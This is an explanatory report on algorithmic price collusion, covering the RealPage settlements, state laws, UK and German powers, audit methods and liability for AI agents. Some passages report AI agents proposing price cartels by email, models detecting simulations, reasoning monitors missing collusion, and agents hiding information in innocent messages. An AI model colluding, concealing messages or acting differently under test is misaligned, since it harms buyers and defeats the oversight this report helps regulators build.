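For five years, the government can also reopen the case if it decides that the settlement has not fully remedied the alleged violations. It would have to show the court a reasonable probability that this is true, but would not have to show that RealPage had broken any of the terms. This clause would matter most if RealPage followed every rule and rents still stayed too high.

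### What the landlords agreed to

By September 2026, five landlords and property managers had also reached federal settlements: Cortland, Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out the terms for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. A second *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes similar duties for Pinnacle.

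Willow Bridge may not use outside software that draws on other landlords' confidential data, and it must accept a monitor unless the vendor certifies that the software complies. It also may not pool data from different owners whose buildings it manages. Without that rule, a property manager could pass information between competing owners just as a software vendor can.

Willow Bridge is also barred from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. The ban covers the kind of agreement that claimants in the Cendyn hotel cases struggled to prove.

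Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News, and LivCor agreed to pay the same amount (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved much larger settlements, worth nearly $360 million, for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). That is only about three months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, although their estimate covers all users of the software and claimants who settle usually accept less than they might win at trial.

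RealPage still faces claims from the states. It argues that the federal settlement leaves nothing in those claims to resolve, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

### Does removing the data solve the problem?

Before the settlement was approved, the American Antitrust Institute (2026) objected that a vendor can align competitors' prices without sharing any data, just by giving them the same pricing rule. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20 per cent rent increase to every landlord in a town. Each might then feel safe raising rents by 10 per cent, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice.

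That might not work, because a landlord could still win tenants by raising its rent less than the others. But in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, offering both sellers the same cooperative rule raised prices considerably without any confidential data. The settlement blocks some shared rules, such as lowering the target number of leases, but it does not forbid RealPage from recommending the rents that would earn the most for its clients as a group.

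Another gap is data that landlords enter themselves. A landlord that has obtained confidential figures about its rivals can type them in, and the software can use them to price that landlord's own buildings. RealPage can't pass these figures on to other clients, and the text of the judgment forbids it from training its models on them, although the American Antitrust Institute thought such training was allowed. Landlords who exchange such figures may be breaking the law anyway, but enforcers would have to catch them one local market at a time.

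Public data may replace some of what RealPage has lost. The property website Zillow, for instance, publishes detailed monthly rent figures. Under one of the landlord judgments, information is not confidential merely because a company sells it by subscription (Department of Justice).

The opposite complaint is that the rules will make useful forecasts worse. A RealPage lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, and Calder-Wang and Kim's recession findings partly support that. A model trained on year-old, state-level data may be slow to detect a slump in one city.

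However, the software can still use advertised rents nearby and the landlord's own current applications and vacancies, which will show if applicants stop coming. The loss is likely to be greater for small or new landlords, who have few records of their own. The exception for borrowed data is meant to help them.

### California and New York

A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, so RealPage's competitors could keep using data that RealPage agreed to stop using. Two state laws apply more widely.

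California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The definition makes no exception for public data.

The law forbids people to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, which was largely illegal already, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Using one is not illegal in itself. The ban on coercion is the bigger change, because claimants don't have to prove that competitors agreed with each other. The law doesn't define coercion. Cutting off a customer for rejecting recommendations would probably count, but scoring customers on how often they reject them, as Cendyn allegedly did with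 its hotels, is less clear-cut.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. In federal court, claimants who rely on parallel prices also need "plus factors". AB 325 requires a complaint to make an agreement plausible, but not to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This standard applies to all complaints under the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law, including those that don't involve software.

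Companies can fairly object that they may have to pay for long lawsuits over harmless software. But claimants usually can't find out what the software calculates until a court lets them demand documents and code. Under a stricter test, a court might dismiss a case before anyone looked at the evidence that would decide it.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", defined as collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing them and recommending rents or other terms. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations. Unlike California's law, New York's does not require proof of a separate agreement among the landlords or of coercion. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates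 free speech by restricting even advice based on public information.

Neither law was written for separate agents that learn high prices by themselves. Under California's law, an agent that only one seller uses is not a common pricing algorithm. If two sellers' agents run on the same language model and read competitors' prices, the sellers might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if there was also an agreement or coercion. New York's law might cover a landlord's own agent that reads neighbours' advertised rents, depending on whether copying public listings counts as collecting data from the landlords who posted them.

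### Britain's hotels investigation and advice to firms

The CMA opened an investigation into the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott on 24 February 2026 (Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026)) and announced it on 2 March. It suspects them of sharing competitively sensitive information through a data tool run by CoStar, which is also under investigation (TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*). Opening an investigation does not mean the CMA has found that any of them broke the law.

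The CMA is concerned that competitors can more easily predict each other's behaviour, and so coordinate, when they can see each other's sensitive data. TLT describes CoStar's product as a price-benchmarking tool, which lets a hotel compare itself with others. The case could therefore show whether a service can break the law by reporting data, even if it never recommends a price.

Two days after announcing the investigation, the CMA published advice for companies that use pricing software. It warned them not to let competitors' confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see that information themselves. A company may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect that its software's recommendations draw on a rival's confidential data. Pricing consultants can also be liable if they use one client's secrets to advise another.

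For language-model agents, the CMA suggested testing how changes in a prompt's wording affect the results and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Experiments by Fish and colleagues support the first suggestion, since two prompts that both looked harmless led to very different prices. Instructions not to collude can overshoot. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, one such instruction pushed prices almost down to cost.

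This advice creates no new legal duties, but a company that ignores it could break competition law and be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels, and a company that shared sensitive information through a common algorithm can now apply for leniency.

### Changing a market without proving an infringement

The CMA can also open a market investigation into whether a feature of a market harms competition. If it finds that one does, it can order changes without showing that companies reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. The law firm Paul, Weiss points to this power as a way to deal with pricing algorithms that respond predictably to each other.

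Britain has already used the power against tacit coordination between people. In 2014 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, found that the structure of the British cement market and the conduct of its largest producers made coordination easier. Without having to prove a cartel, it required one producer to sell a cement plant, restricted the publication of recent production and sales figures, and banned producers from announcing price increases in general letters to customers.

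Germany's Federal Cartel Office has had a similar power since November 2023, under section 32f of the country's competition act. After studying an industry, it can declare that there is a significant and continuing malfunction of competition. It can then impose remedies on companies that contribute substantially to the problem, even if they have broken no law. The section lists uniform or coordinated conduct as one possible sign of a malfunction. The office can use this power only if its ordinary powers seem unlikely to be enough. In March 2025 it opened proceedings into wholesale fuel under the section.

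The table compares how these rules would apply to two sellers whose separate agents use only public data and never communicate.

| Rule | Where it applies | Would it reach the two agents? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | One vendor's rent software | No |
| California's AB 325 | Any industry | No, without an agreement or coercion |
| New York's law | Residential rents | Possibly |
| UK market investigation | Any market | Yes, if a feature of the market harms competition |
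| Germany's section 32f | Any market | Yes, if the malfunction is significant and continuing |

The British and German powers also partly address Stephen Breyer's objection about remedies, because an authority could use them to change the conditions that make coordination easy. For example, it could limit how often sellers reprice, which would narrow the differences in speed that Brown and MacKay studied.

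A market investigation, like an FTC order under Section 5, changes only future conduct. That weakens the objection companies may raise that it is unfair to face an order when they have done nothing illegal. But it also deters less, because a company that suspects its agent is holding prices high can keep the profits it makes until an authority acts.

The authority must still show that competition is working badly, which is hard without knowing the competitive price. A British market investigation can also last 18 months, or two years with an extension, before any remedy takes effect. By then a seller might have replaced its agent several times, so a limit on how often sellers can reprice would probably stay useful for longer than a ban on a particular algorithm.

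## How can anyone tell whether an algorithm is colluding?

Nobody can tell from prices alone whether an algorithm is colluding. An auditor who has a seller's own records can sometimes show that it kept passing up profitable price cuts, which is good evidence that it was not competing. Inspecting the software is of limited help, because the same program can compete in one market and keep prices high in another.

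### What prices can reveal

Authorities usually start with prices because they can often collect them without the sellers' help. A price screen is a statistical search for patterns that competition would rarely produce. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest looking for prices that stay above the competitive level, or for higher margins where there are fewer sellers. To use the first pattern, an authority has to estimate the competitive price. The second can occur without collusion, because the competitive price is higher when there are fewer sellers. Neither pattern shows which seller's agent is responsible.

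The CMA said in March 2026 that it was screening for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older tools. It did not describe the method, so outsiders can't judge how often the screen is right. It uses the results as one kind of evidence among several and still relies on legal and economic analysis.

Germany has unusually good data for a collusion screen, because a unit of the Federal Cartel Office collects every price change at the country's petrol stations and passes them on to consumer apps. Petrol is also easy to study, because one station's fuel is much like another's and wholesale prices are available for estimating margins. But Assad and colleagues could not tell from the data which stations used pricing software, or whether that software had learned to collude. The database may also make collusion easier, since stations can use it to see a rival's price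 cut almost immediately.

Parallel prices are weak evidence too. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then.

A high price is just as hard to interpret when the seller's cost is unknown. In a simulated market that the same researchers use, each buyer values each of two products at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and buys the better bargain if either is worth its price. When the rival charges 0.65, a seller that charges a lower price p sells to a share 0.939 − p of the buyers. With a unit cost of c, its average profit per buyer is

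(p − c) × (0.939 − p),

which is highest at p = (0.939 + c)/2. If the unit cost is 0.10, the best price is about 0.52, and a seller that charges 0.60 is holding back from a profitable cut. If the cost is 0.26, then 0.60 is the best price. An outsider sees 0.60 in both cases.

Auctions are easier to screen than ordinary shops, where nobody has a record of the customers a lower price would have attracted. When the lowest bid wins a contract, an investigator who has all the bids can work out what a firm would have won by bidding less. Hartline and colleagues report that Sylvain Chassang and co-authors used this method to test for competition in real procurement auctions.

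### Measuring the price cuts a seller passed up

Hartline and colleagues propose checking the seller's own data for missed opportunities to profit. A colluding seller passes up profitable price cuts that a competing seller would make if it found them, because keeping the price high earns it more in the long run. The seller's regret measures how much profit it gave up.

Let p_t be the price the seller charged in round t, and x_t(p) the number of units it would have sold in that round at price p, given what its rivals charged. Its profit at price p would have been u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p). A replacement rule σ swaps each price the seller used for another, for example "whenever you charged 5, charge 4." Over T rounds, the regret is

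R = max over all σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, then averages the extra profit over all rounds. Hartline and colleagues call this calibrated regret, and others call it swap regret. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) contrasts it with external regret, which compares the seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned throughout.

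Suppose a unit costs 1 and a seller can charge 2, 4 or 5. In two busy rounds the seller charges 5, the same as its rival. In two quiet rounds it charges 2. The table shows the profit each price would have earned.

| Round | Price charged | Profit at 2 | Profit at 4 | Profit at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (busy) | 5 | 20 | 54 | 40 |
| 2 (busy) | 5 | 20 | 54 | 40 |
| 3 (quiet) | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 (quiet) | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

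The seller earned 40 + 40 + 20 + 20 = 120. The best single price, 4, would have earned 114, so the external regret is negative and shows no problem. But if the seller had replaced each 5 with a 4 and kept the 2s, it would have earned 148. Its calibrated regret is (148 − 120)/4 = 7 per round, almost a quarter of its average profit.

External regret doesn't reveal the problem here because the seller can tell busy rounds from quiet ones, and the money it earns that way offsets what it gave up by not cutting prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that external regret can fail even when no seller has such private knowledge. They construct a market in which one seller gets a standard learning algorithm to set high prices in a substantial share of the rounds, while the external regret of both sellers shrinks towards zero.

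The formula holds the rivals' prices fixed, so it makes no allowance for a seller that kept its price at 5 because it feared a price war. The audit therefore requires sellers to ignore their competitors' reactions, which Stephen Breyer thought no court could sensibly order. This requirement lets the audit detect tacit collusion, but it is also the best reason to object to the audit. A petrol station whose neighbour matches every cut within minutes could fail just for declining to start a price war it can't win.

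### What a seller has to record, and what a pass means

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the number of units sold, and the probabilities with which the software chose among its possible prices. The auditor does not need competitors' records or the program's code.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. Suppose the software picks a price of 4 at random in 10 per cent of rounds and sells 18 units each time. The auditor counts 18/0.1 = 180 units for those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages to the correct 18. These estimates are very noisy for prices the software rarely tries, so the original audit required sellers to try every price occasionally.

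The 2025 version drops that requirement and instead makes assumptions unfavourable to the seller. If a seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as it did at the next lower price it tried. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the largest possible sales. A colluding seller therefore can't pass by avoiding low prices.

Some language-model agents, such as the summary agents that Bichler and colleagues tested, already produce the records an auditor needs. If an agent outputs only a single price, though, an auditor might have to run the same prompt many times to find out how often it would output a different one.

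The auditor picks a regret threshold r and an error rate α, such as 5 per cent. With enough data, Hartline and colleagues guarantee two things:

- A seller whose regret is at most r, even under the unfavourable assumptions, passes at least 95 per cent of the time.
- A seller whose regret under those assumptions is at least 2r, whatever its cost within the range the auditor considers plausible, fails at least 95 per cent of the time.

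They don't cover sellers in between. A pass also applies only to the period audited. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between colluding and competing software would pass if it happened to run the competing one.

When every seller's regret shrinks towards zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices while the others kept to theirs. Bichler and colleagues note that if products are identical and the cheapest seller makes every sale, each seller in such an equilibrium earns at most a margin of one price step, or one cent if prices move in cents.

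Honest sellers can meet the standard with familiar software. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a common algorithm whose external regret is on average at most 2h√(ln k / n) after n rounds with k prices, where h is the highest possible profit in a round. With ten prices and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3 per cent of h. The bound assumes that the seller can work out what every price would have earned. A known method converts such algorithms into ones with low calibrated regret. A seller with poor software could fail the audit without colluding, but Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain.

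### Where the regret audit is weak

An auditor who doesn't know a seller's cost can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning sellers, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, in the simulated market described above. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.30 would let it pass.

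The high prices looked like those of a less efficient competitor, even though nobody had entered false costs into the software. The researchers suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the industry and requiring outside vendors to log the costs that sellers enter.

The audit may also need an enormous amount of data. If p̄ is the highest possible price and π is the lowest probability with which the software chooses any price it uses, the guarantees hold once the number of rounds T reaches

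T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

For a seller with only three prices, each charged at least 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives about 1.3 million rounds when p̄ = 1, r = 0.1 and α = 0.05. That is 24 years of repricing every ten minutes. A threshold of 0.1 would also be much too high to catch the colluding seller in the simulation, whose regret was only 0.012. Lowering r to 0.006 requires almost 280 times as many rounds.

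These figures are upper limits, so an audit may need far less data. In the simulation, a million rounds were enough for the estimates to show the difference between the two assumed costs. But without the formal guarantee, a seller accused of collusion could reasonably dispute the result. Hartline and colleagues accept that their method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

### High prices without threats

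Banning software that punishes price cuts would not be enough to prevent high prices, though it might seem simpler than limiting regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a low-regret learner can reach high prices against a rival that never reacts to it.

Suppose neither seller has any costs, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The rival picks prices between 0 and 1 at random, with every price equally likely. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the rival's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit, p(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there. Buyers then pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

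The rival can raise prices further by choosing high ones more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues used a computer to look for the best way to do this. In the best version they found with 100 possible prices, the learner earns about the same at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, and a tiny adjustment makes 0.98 its best choice. The learner then sells in just over a third of rounds, when the rival happens to charge even more. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, and the two sellers split the profit roughly equally. The researchers found similar results with up to 200 possible prices. For the general case, they proved a much smaller increase, which still leaves prices well above the competitive level.

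An investigator who searched for retaliation would find none. A regret audit would flag the rival, which could have won all the sales by undercutting the learner in every round, but the learner would pass. An authority that audited only the learner would therefore find nothing wrong, even though buyers pay three-quarters of the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues point out that prices cannot stay this high if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, so an authority has to audit all the sellers.

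It is debatable whether the rival should fail the test. The rival's regret is high because the formula ignores how the learner would react to undercutting. If the rival did start undercutting, the learner would adapt and both would earn less profit.

### Reading the code and testing the program

Reading the program works well for repricing tools that follow fixed rules. When software learns, its code mostly describes how it learns, and its strategy depends on the numbers it has stored. Hartline and colleagues add that code review takes expensive experts, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a large neural network. Regulators could instead require a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, an option the 2025 sequel discusses. Someone would first have to write a specification that rules out collusion but still allows ordinary responses to competitors' prices.

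An auditor can also run the software in a test market and force a rival to cut its price to see whether the software punishes the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning. But den Boer and colleagues showed that a response that looks like punishment may not be punishment. The test would also miss the non-reacting rival in the previous example, which would not respond to the cut.

Test markets also differ from real ones. Pricing software may use so many kinds of data that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A developer could design software to behave well only during tests, and Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning. Some language models already detect that they are in a simulation, though no one designed them to.

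Language-model agents are easier to test in one respect, because the model keeps no memory between requests. An auditor with the stored prompts can replay a real round, change only the competitor's price and see how the answer changes. Lee and Park recommend tests with hypothetical competitor prices, but warn that they need a lot of computing and may fail if the agent detects them. Replaying real records should make detection less likely, because the prompt looks like an ordinary one. But to see a punishment that lasts several rounds, the auditor would have to simulate the later rounds too.

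### Prompts and written reasoning as evidence

A prompt can contain direct evidence of collusion, such as an instruction to match a named competitor, but more often it contains only a harmless instruction to maximise profit. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need more than the prompt and the name of the underlying model, because the deployer's other choices, such as which market data the agent sees, also affect prices. The competitor's software affects them too, and a seller's files may contain nothing about it.

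The effect of wording also varies by model. Lee and Park tested a profit prompt with and without a sentence stating that a lower price may increase sales. In markets with two sellers, Claude Haiku 4.5's average profit gain fell from 0.72 to 0.02 when the sentence was added, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed above 0.9. There were only six runs per model and Haiku's results varied widely, so the size of its drop is uncertain. Still, an auditor could not have predicted from the prompts that one model would respond so much more than the other.

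Many models write out their reasoning before they name a price, and an auditor could read it for signs of collusion. Lee and Park tested whether that reasoning is accurate, and whether accuracy is a sign of competitive pricing. They ran nine models in 300-round markets and measured two things:

- **Causes.** They listed what each agent said influenced what, such as its rival's price affecting its own sales, and used statistical tests to find which of these links appeared in the market data. A score of 1 is a perfect match.
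- **Intent.** They compared how often an agent wrote in competitive or cooperative terms with how often it priced below or above its rival's last price. A score of 0 means no gap between the two.

The table shows the results with two sellers.

| Model | Profit gain | Match on causes | Gap in intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
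| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Five other open models | −0.30 to −2.20 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

GPT-5 described the causes most accurately, but its profits were more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Sonnet earned close to monopoly profits and reported its intentions honestly, but it described the causes much less accurately. Across the nine models, profit gain was not significantly related to how accurately a model described the causes. With three sellers, GPT-5 again described the causes most accurately and earned more than it would have under competition.

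Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't serve as the only safeguard. The results don't support the stronger claim in their title, that such monitoring cannot detect collusion. They acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised coordination in what the Claude models wrote. The study does show that an agent's prices can't be trusted just because it explains them accurately. The study's measure of intent is crude, since it sorts the agents' writing by key words and counts any price above the rival's last one as cooperative.

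Agents might also learn to hide what they are doing, so that an auditor who searched their messages for prices would find nothing. The CMA cites an experiment by Sumeet Motwani and co-authors in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to conceal it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

### What each method misses and what it costs

| Method | What it can miss | Main cost |
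|---|---|---|
| Price screen | Collusion that looks like high costs or strong demand | Market-wide data, and investigations of innocent sellers |
| Regret audit | Collusion that fits a wrongly assumed cost | Detailed records, random price trials and many rounds |
| Code review | Strategies the software learns after installation | Expert time and exposure of trade secrets |
| Test market | Behaviour that appears only in the real market | Building a realistic simulation and running it repeatedly |
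| Prompts and reasoning | High prices that nobody asked for or described as collusion | Storing and reading large amounts of text |

Random price trials can be expensive for the seller. If its software has ten prices to choose from and must charge each at least 1 per cent of the time, it may have to pick a price at random in 10 per cent of rounds. Under the 2025 version of the regret audit, a seller can skip these trials, but the audit then uses unfavourable assumptions that make it harder to pass.

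At an error rate of 5 per cent, an authority that audited 1,000 competitive sellers could also wrongly fail as many as 50 of them. It would make fewer mistakes if it audited only in markets that a price screen had flagged, but it would miss any collusion the screen had overlooked.

The auditor also needs records that the seller must start keeping before anyone suspects it of collusion. Past prices may survive on a marketplace or in a public database, but the probabilities behind them, the seller's costs and the exact prompts will be lost unless the seller saved them at the time.

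## Who is liable for what a general AI agent does in a market?

A company that deploys an AI agent will usually be held responsible for what the agent does, even if the company only set a goal and did not know how the agent pursued it. But buyers can recover money only if the conduct was unlawful, which under competition law mostly depends on what people agreed, intended or knew.

### Why an agent's acts count as its deployer's

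An AI agent owns nothing and has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or fine it. If its deployer weren't liable for what it did either, any company could escape liability for its decisions by automating them. American law avoids this by treating software as a tool of the person who uses it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, takes this view and holds that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense.

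British regulators compare AI agents to staff instead. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance, published in March 2026, covers dealings with consumers, such as refunds and marketing, but the authority's research paper from the same day, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), applies the principle to prices as well. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the American FTC also holds companies responsible for their agents under consumer protection law.

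The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

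*Moffatt* is a weak precedent for general agents. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and Air Canada never explained its argument. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate; he did not hold it automatically liable. He also reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website, which hardly describes an agent that emails suppliers and spends money.

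A deployer might argue that its agent went beyond its job, as employers sometimes do when an employee's wrongdoing had nothing to do with the work. That defence could help the owner of a repricing tool that began writing to competitors. It would be weak for someone who gave a general agent the shop's email account and asked only for profit, because those instructions put almost no limits on the agent's job.

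### Two shops whose agents agree on a price

Suppose two online shops each pay 20 for the same bicycle lock and sell it for 26. Each owner lets a general AI agent set prices and use an email account, with the sole instruction to make as much profit as possible. One agent emails the other shop to propose that neither sell below 35, and the other shop's agent accepts. Neither owner reads the emails. Several models have behaved like these agents in the vending-machine simulations.

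If two employees had sent those emails, the shops would have fixed prices, which an American court would treat as illegal in itself. Software is usually compared to a tool or an employee, but neither comparison fully settles who is liable. If the agent is a tool, its emails are the shop's emails, but no person at the shop agreed to anything. A shop can be liable for an agreement an employee made without its managers' knowledge, but to treat the agent the same way, a court would first have to accept that software can agree. The question appears to be untested in court.

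Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew of the terms or reviewed them. The Sherman Act contains no such rule. Still, it would be odd if emails between agents could commit a shop to buying 500 locks but could not count as an agreement on what to charge for them.

Intent matters more in a criminal case than in a civil one. Buyers who sue over price-fixing have to prove the agreement, but not that the shops meant any harm. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent. Courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction although the hotel's purchasing agent had acted against company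 policy and his instructions. But that agent was a person, and a prosecutor in the lock case would have to attribute intent to software, so a civil claim seems much more likely to succeed.

In the EU, the nearest precedent is *VM Remonts*, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2016. A company had hired a subcontractor to help it bid for a public contract in Latvia. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*, the subcontractor used that company's bid to prepare two competitors' bids without telling it. The court treated employees and independent contractors differently. A company answers for its employees' collusion even if they disobeyed instructions, as Informa Connect explains. It answers for a contractor's collusion only if at least one of these conditions holds:

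- It directed or controlled the contractor.
- It knew of the collusion and meant to contribute to it.
- It could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk.

An agent that the shop runs itself probably falls under the first condition. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control. On this view, a line in the prompt forbidding collusion would not protect the owner if the agent ignored it. However, *Algorithmic Collusion*, a commentary on Article 101, treats software under human control and software that acts autonomously as separate cases, and an agent with only a profit goal looks more like autonomous software. If the shop buys a complete pricing service from a vendor that runs the agent, the third condition may decide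 the case.

An owner who reads the emails and does nothing is in a much worse position. Under *Eturas*, a company that knows of a collusive proposal and neither objects to it nor reports it can be presumed to have joined in, which gives owners a reason not to read the emails. It is also unclear how the rule applies when a shop's agent opens a rival's proposal and never answers. If the shop is treated as knowing whatever its agent has read, it might have to object to an email that no person has seen.

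### The same price without the messages

Now suppose the agents never write to each other. Each reads the other's public listings, and after a few weeks both charge 35. The table compares this with the original case and two cases in between.

| What the agents do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on 35 by email | Price-fixing, if a court accepts that software can agree for its owner | Probably price-fixing |
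| One emails its planned prices and the other silently follows | Agreement harder to prove, but the FTC could act on an invitation to collude | Probably a concerted practice |
| One announces publicly that it will charge 35 if others do | Agreement harder still to prove, though the FTC might act | Possibly a concerted practice |
| Each watches the other's listings | Lawful | Lawful in principle |

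The middle cases are riskier in the EU because rivals can be liable there without making a deal. The European Commission thinks that swapping sensitive information can by itself create a common understanding between competitors, and that a public announcement can have much the same effect as a private one unless customers benefit from the information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* lists agents that exchange pricing signals or coordinate bids among the practices British regulators are watching.

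In the last case, each owner is still responsible for its agent's prices, but has done nothing illegal by charging them. This would be true even if an owner watched both prices climb and left the agent running. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis considers it lawful in principle in the EU to use a pricing tool independently on public data, though it sees considerable uncertainty about more powerful future tools. In all four cases, buyers pay 9 more for a lock if both shops end up charging 35.

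### Could the provider, the vendor or the marketplace be liable?

If both shops' agents run on the same model, the model provider may have influenced both prices, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices. But a provider that sells a general model to thousands of companies and keeps their data separate has not arranged an agreement among them. A hub-and-spoke claim would need evidence that the shops relied on each other to use the model in a certain way.

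Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, made a broader case against holding providers liable in 2024, when he dissented from the agency's decision to penalise Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. That argument is less convincing when the agent itself proposes the cartel, because no user has misused anything. Providers can also influence such behaviour through training, and some models in Andon Labs' simulations did refuse to collude. But a provider doesn't know what a lock costs or who sells it, so it can more easily train a model to refuse price-fixing by email than stop it from matching a rival's public price.

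The vendor that turns a model into a shopkeeping agent knows more, because it writes the standard instructions and chooses which data the agent sees. Authorities have already acted against vendors. In May 2026, according to the law firm Bristows, Denmark's competition authority issued a formal warning over an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In one of the authority's examples, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average. A carpenter could follow that advice without speaking to a competitor. A vendor that runs the agents of both lock shops would be even more exposed to liability, because it could read both sides of their correspondence.

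A marketplace can see every listing, so it may notice that prices have risen together, but competition law doesn't generally require a host to report suspicious prices. The booking platform in *Eturas* had proposed the discount cap and built it into its software, while a marketplace that merely hosts both shops has done neither. The marketplace would be more exposed to liability if it carried the agents' messages, learned of the cartel and kept helping it.

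The Competition and Markets Authority still holds a business responsible for an agent that somebody else built, so a shop that blames its vendor may have to recover its losses from the vendor through their contract.

### Strict liability, negligence or a duty to prevent foreseeable collusion

Under strict liability, an owner would pay for any overcharge that its agent's collusion caused, however careful the owner had been. The owner would have to weigh that risk before using an agent, and would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards. But a colluding seller, unlike a careless driver, profits from the harm, so whether liability deters collusion depends on the size of the payment.

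Suppose each lock shop sells 500 locks a month and loses no sales at the higher price. The extra 9 per lock earns it 54,000 a year. If a court merely made it repay that sum, the shop would break even when buyers won their case and gain whenever they didn't notice. American courts award three times the loss. If q is the chance that buyers detect the collusion and win, a year of it earns the shop on average

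54,000 − 3q × 54,000 = 54,000 × (1 − 3q).

Collusion therefore pays unless q is above one third. Preventing it costs money too. If checking the agent's emails costs 6,000 a year and lowers the chance of a year-long cartel from 30 to 5 per cent, the check is worthwhile only when

0.25 × 54,000 × (3q − 1) > 6,000,

which requires q to be above about 0.48. Fines, legal costs and liability for the other shop's sales would lower that figure. The main objection to strict liability is that care can't always prevent the harm, because the price also depends on the competitor's agent.

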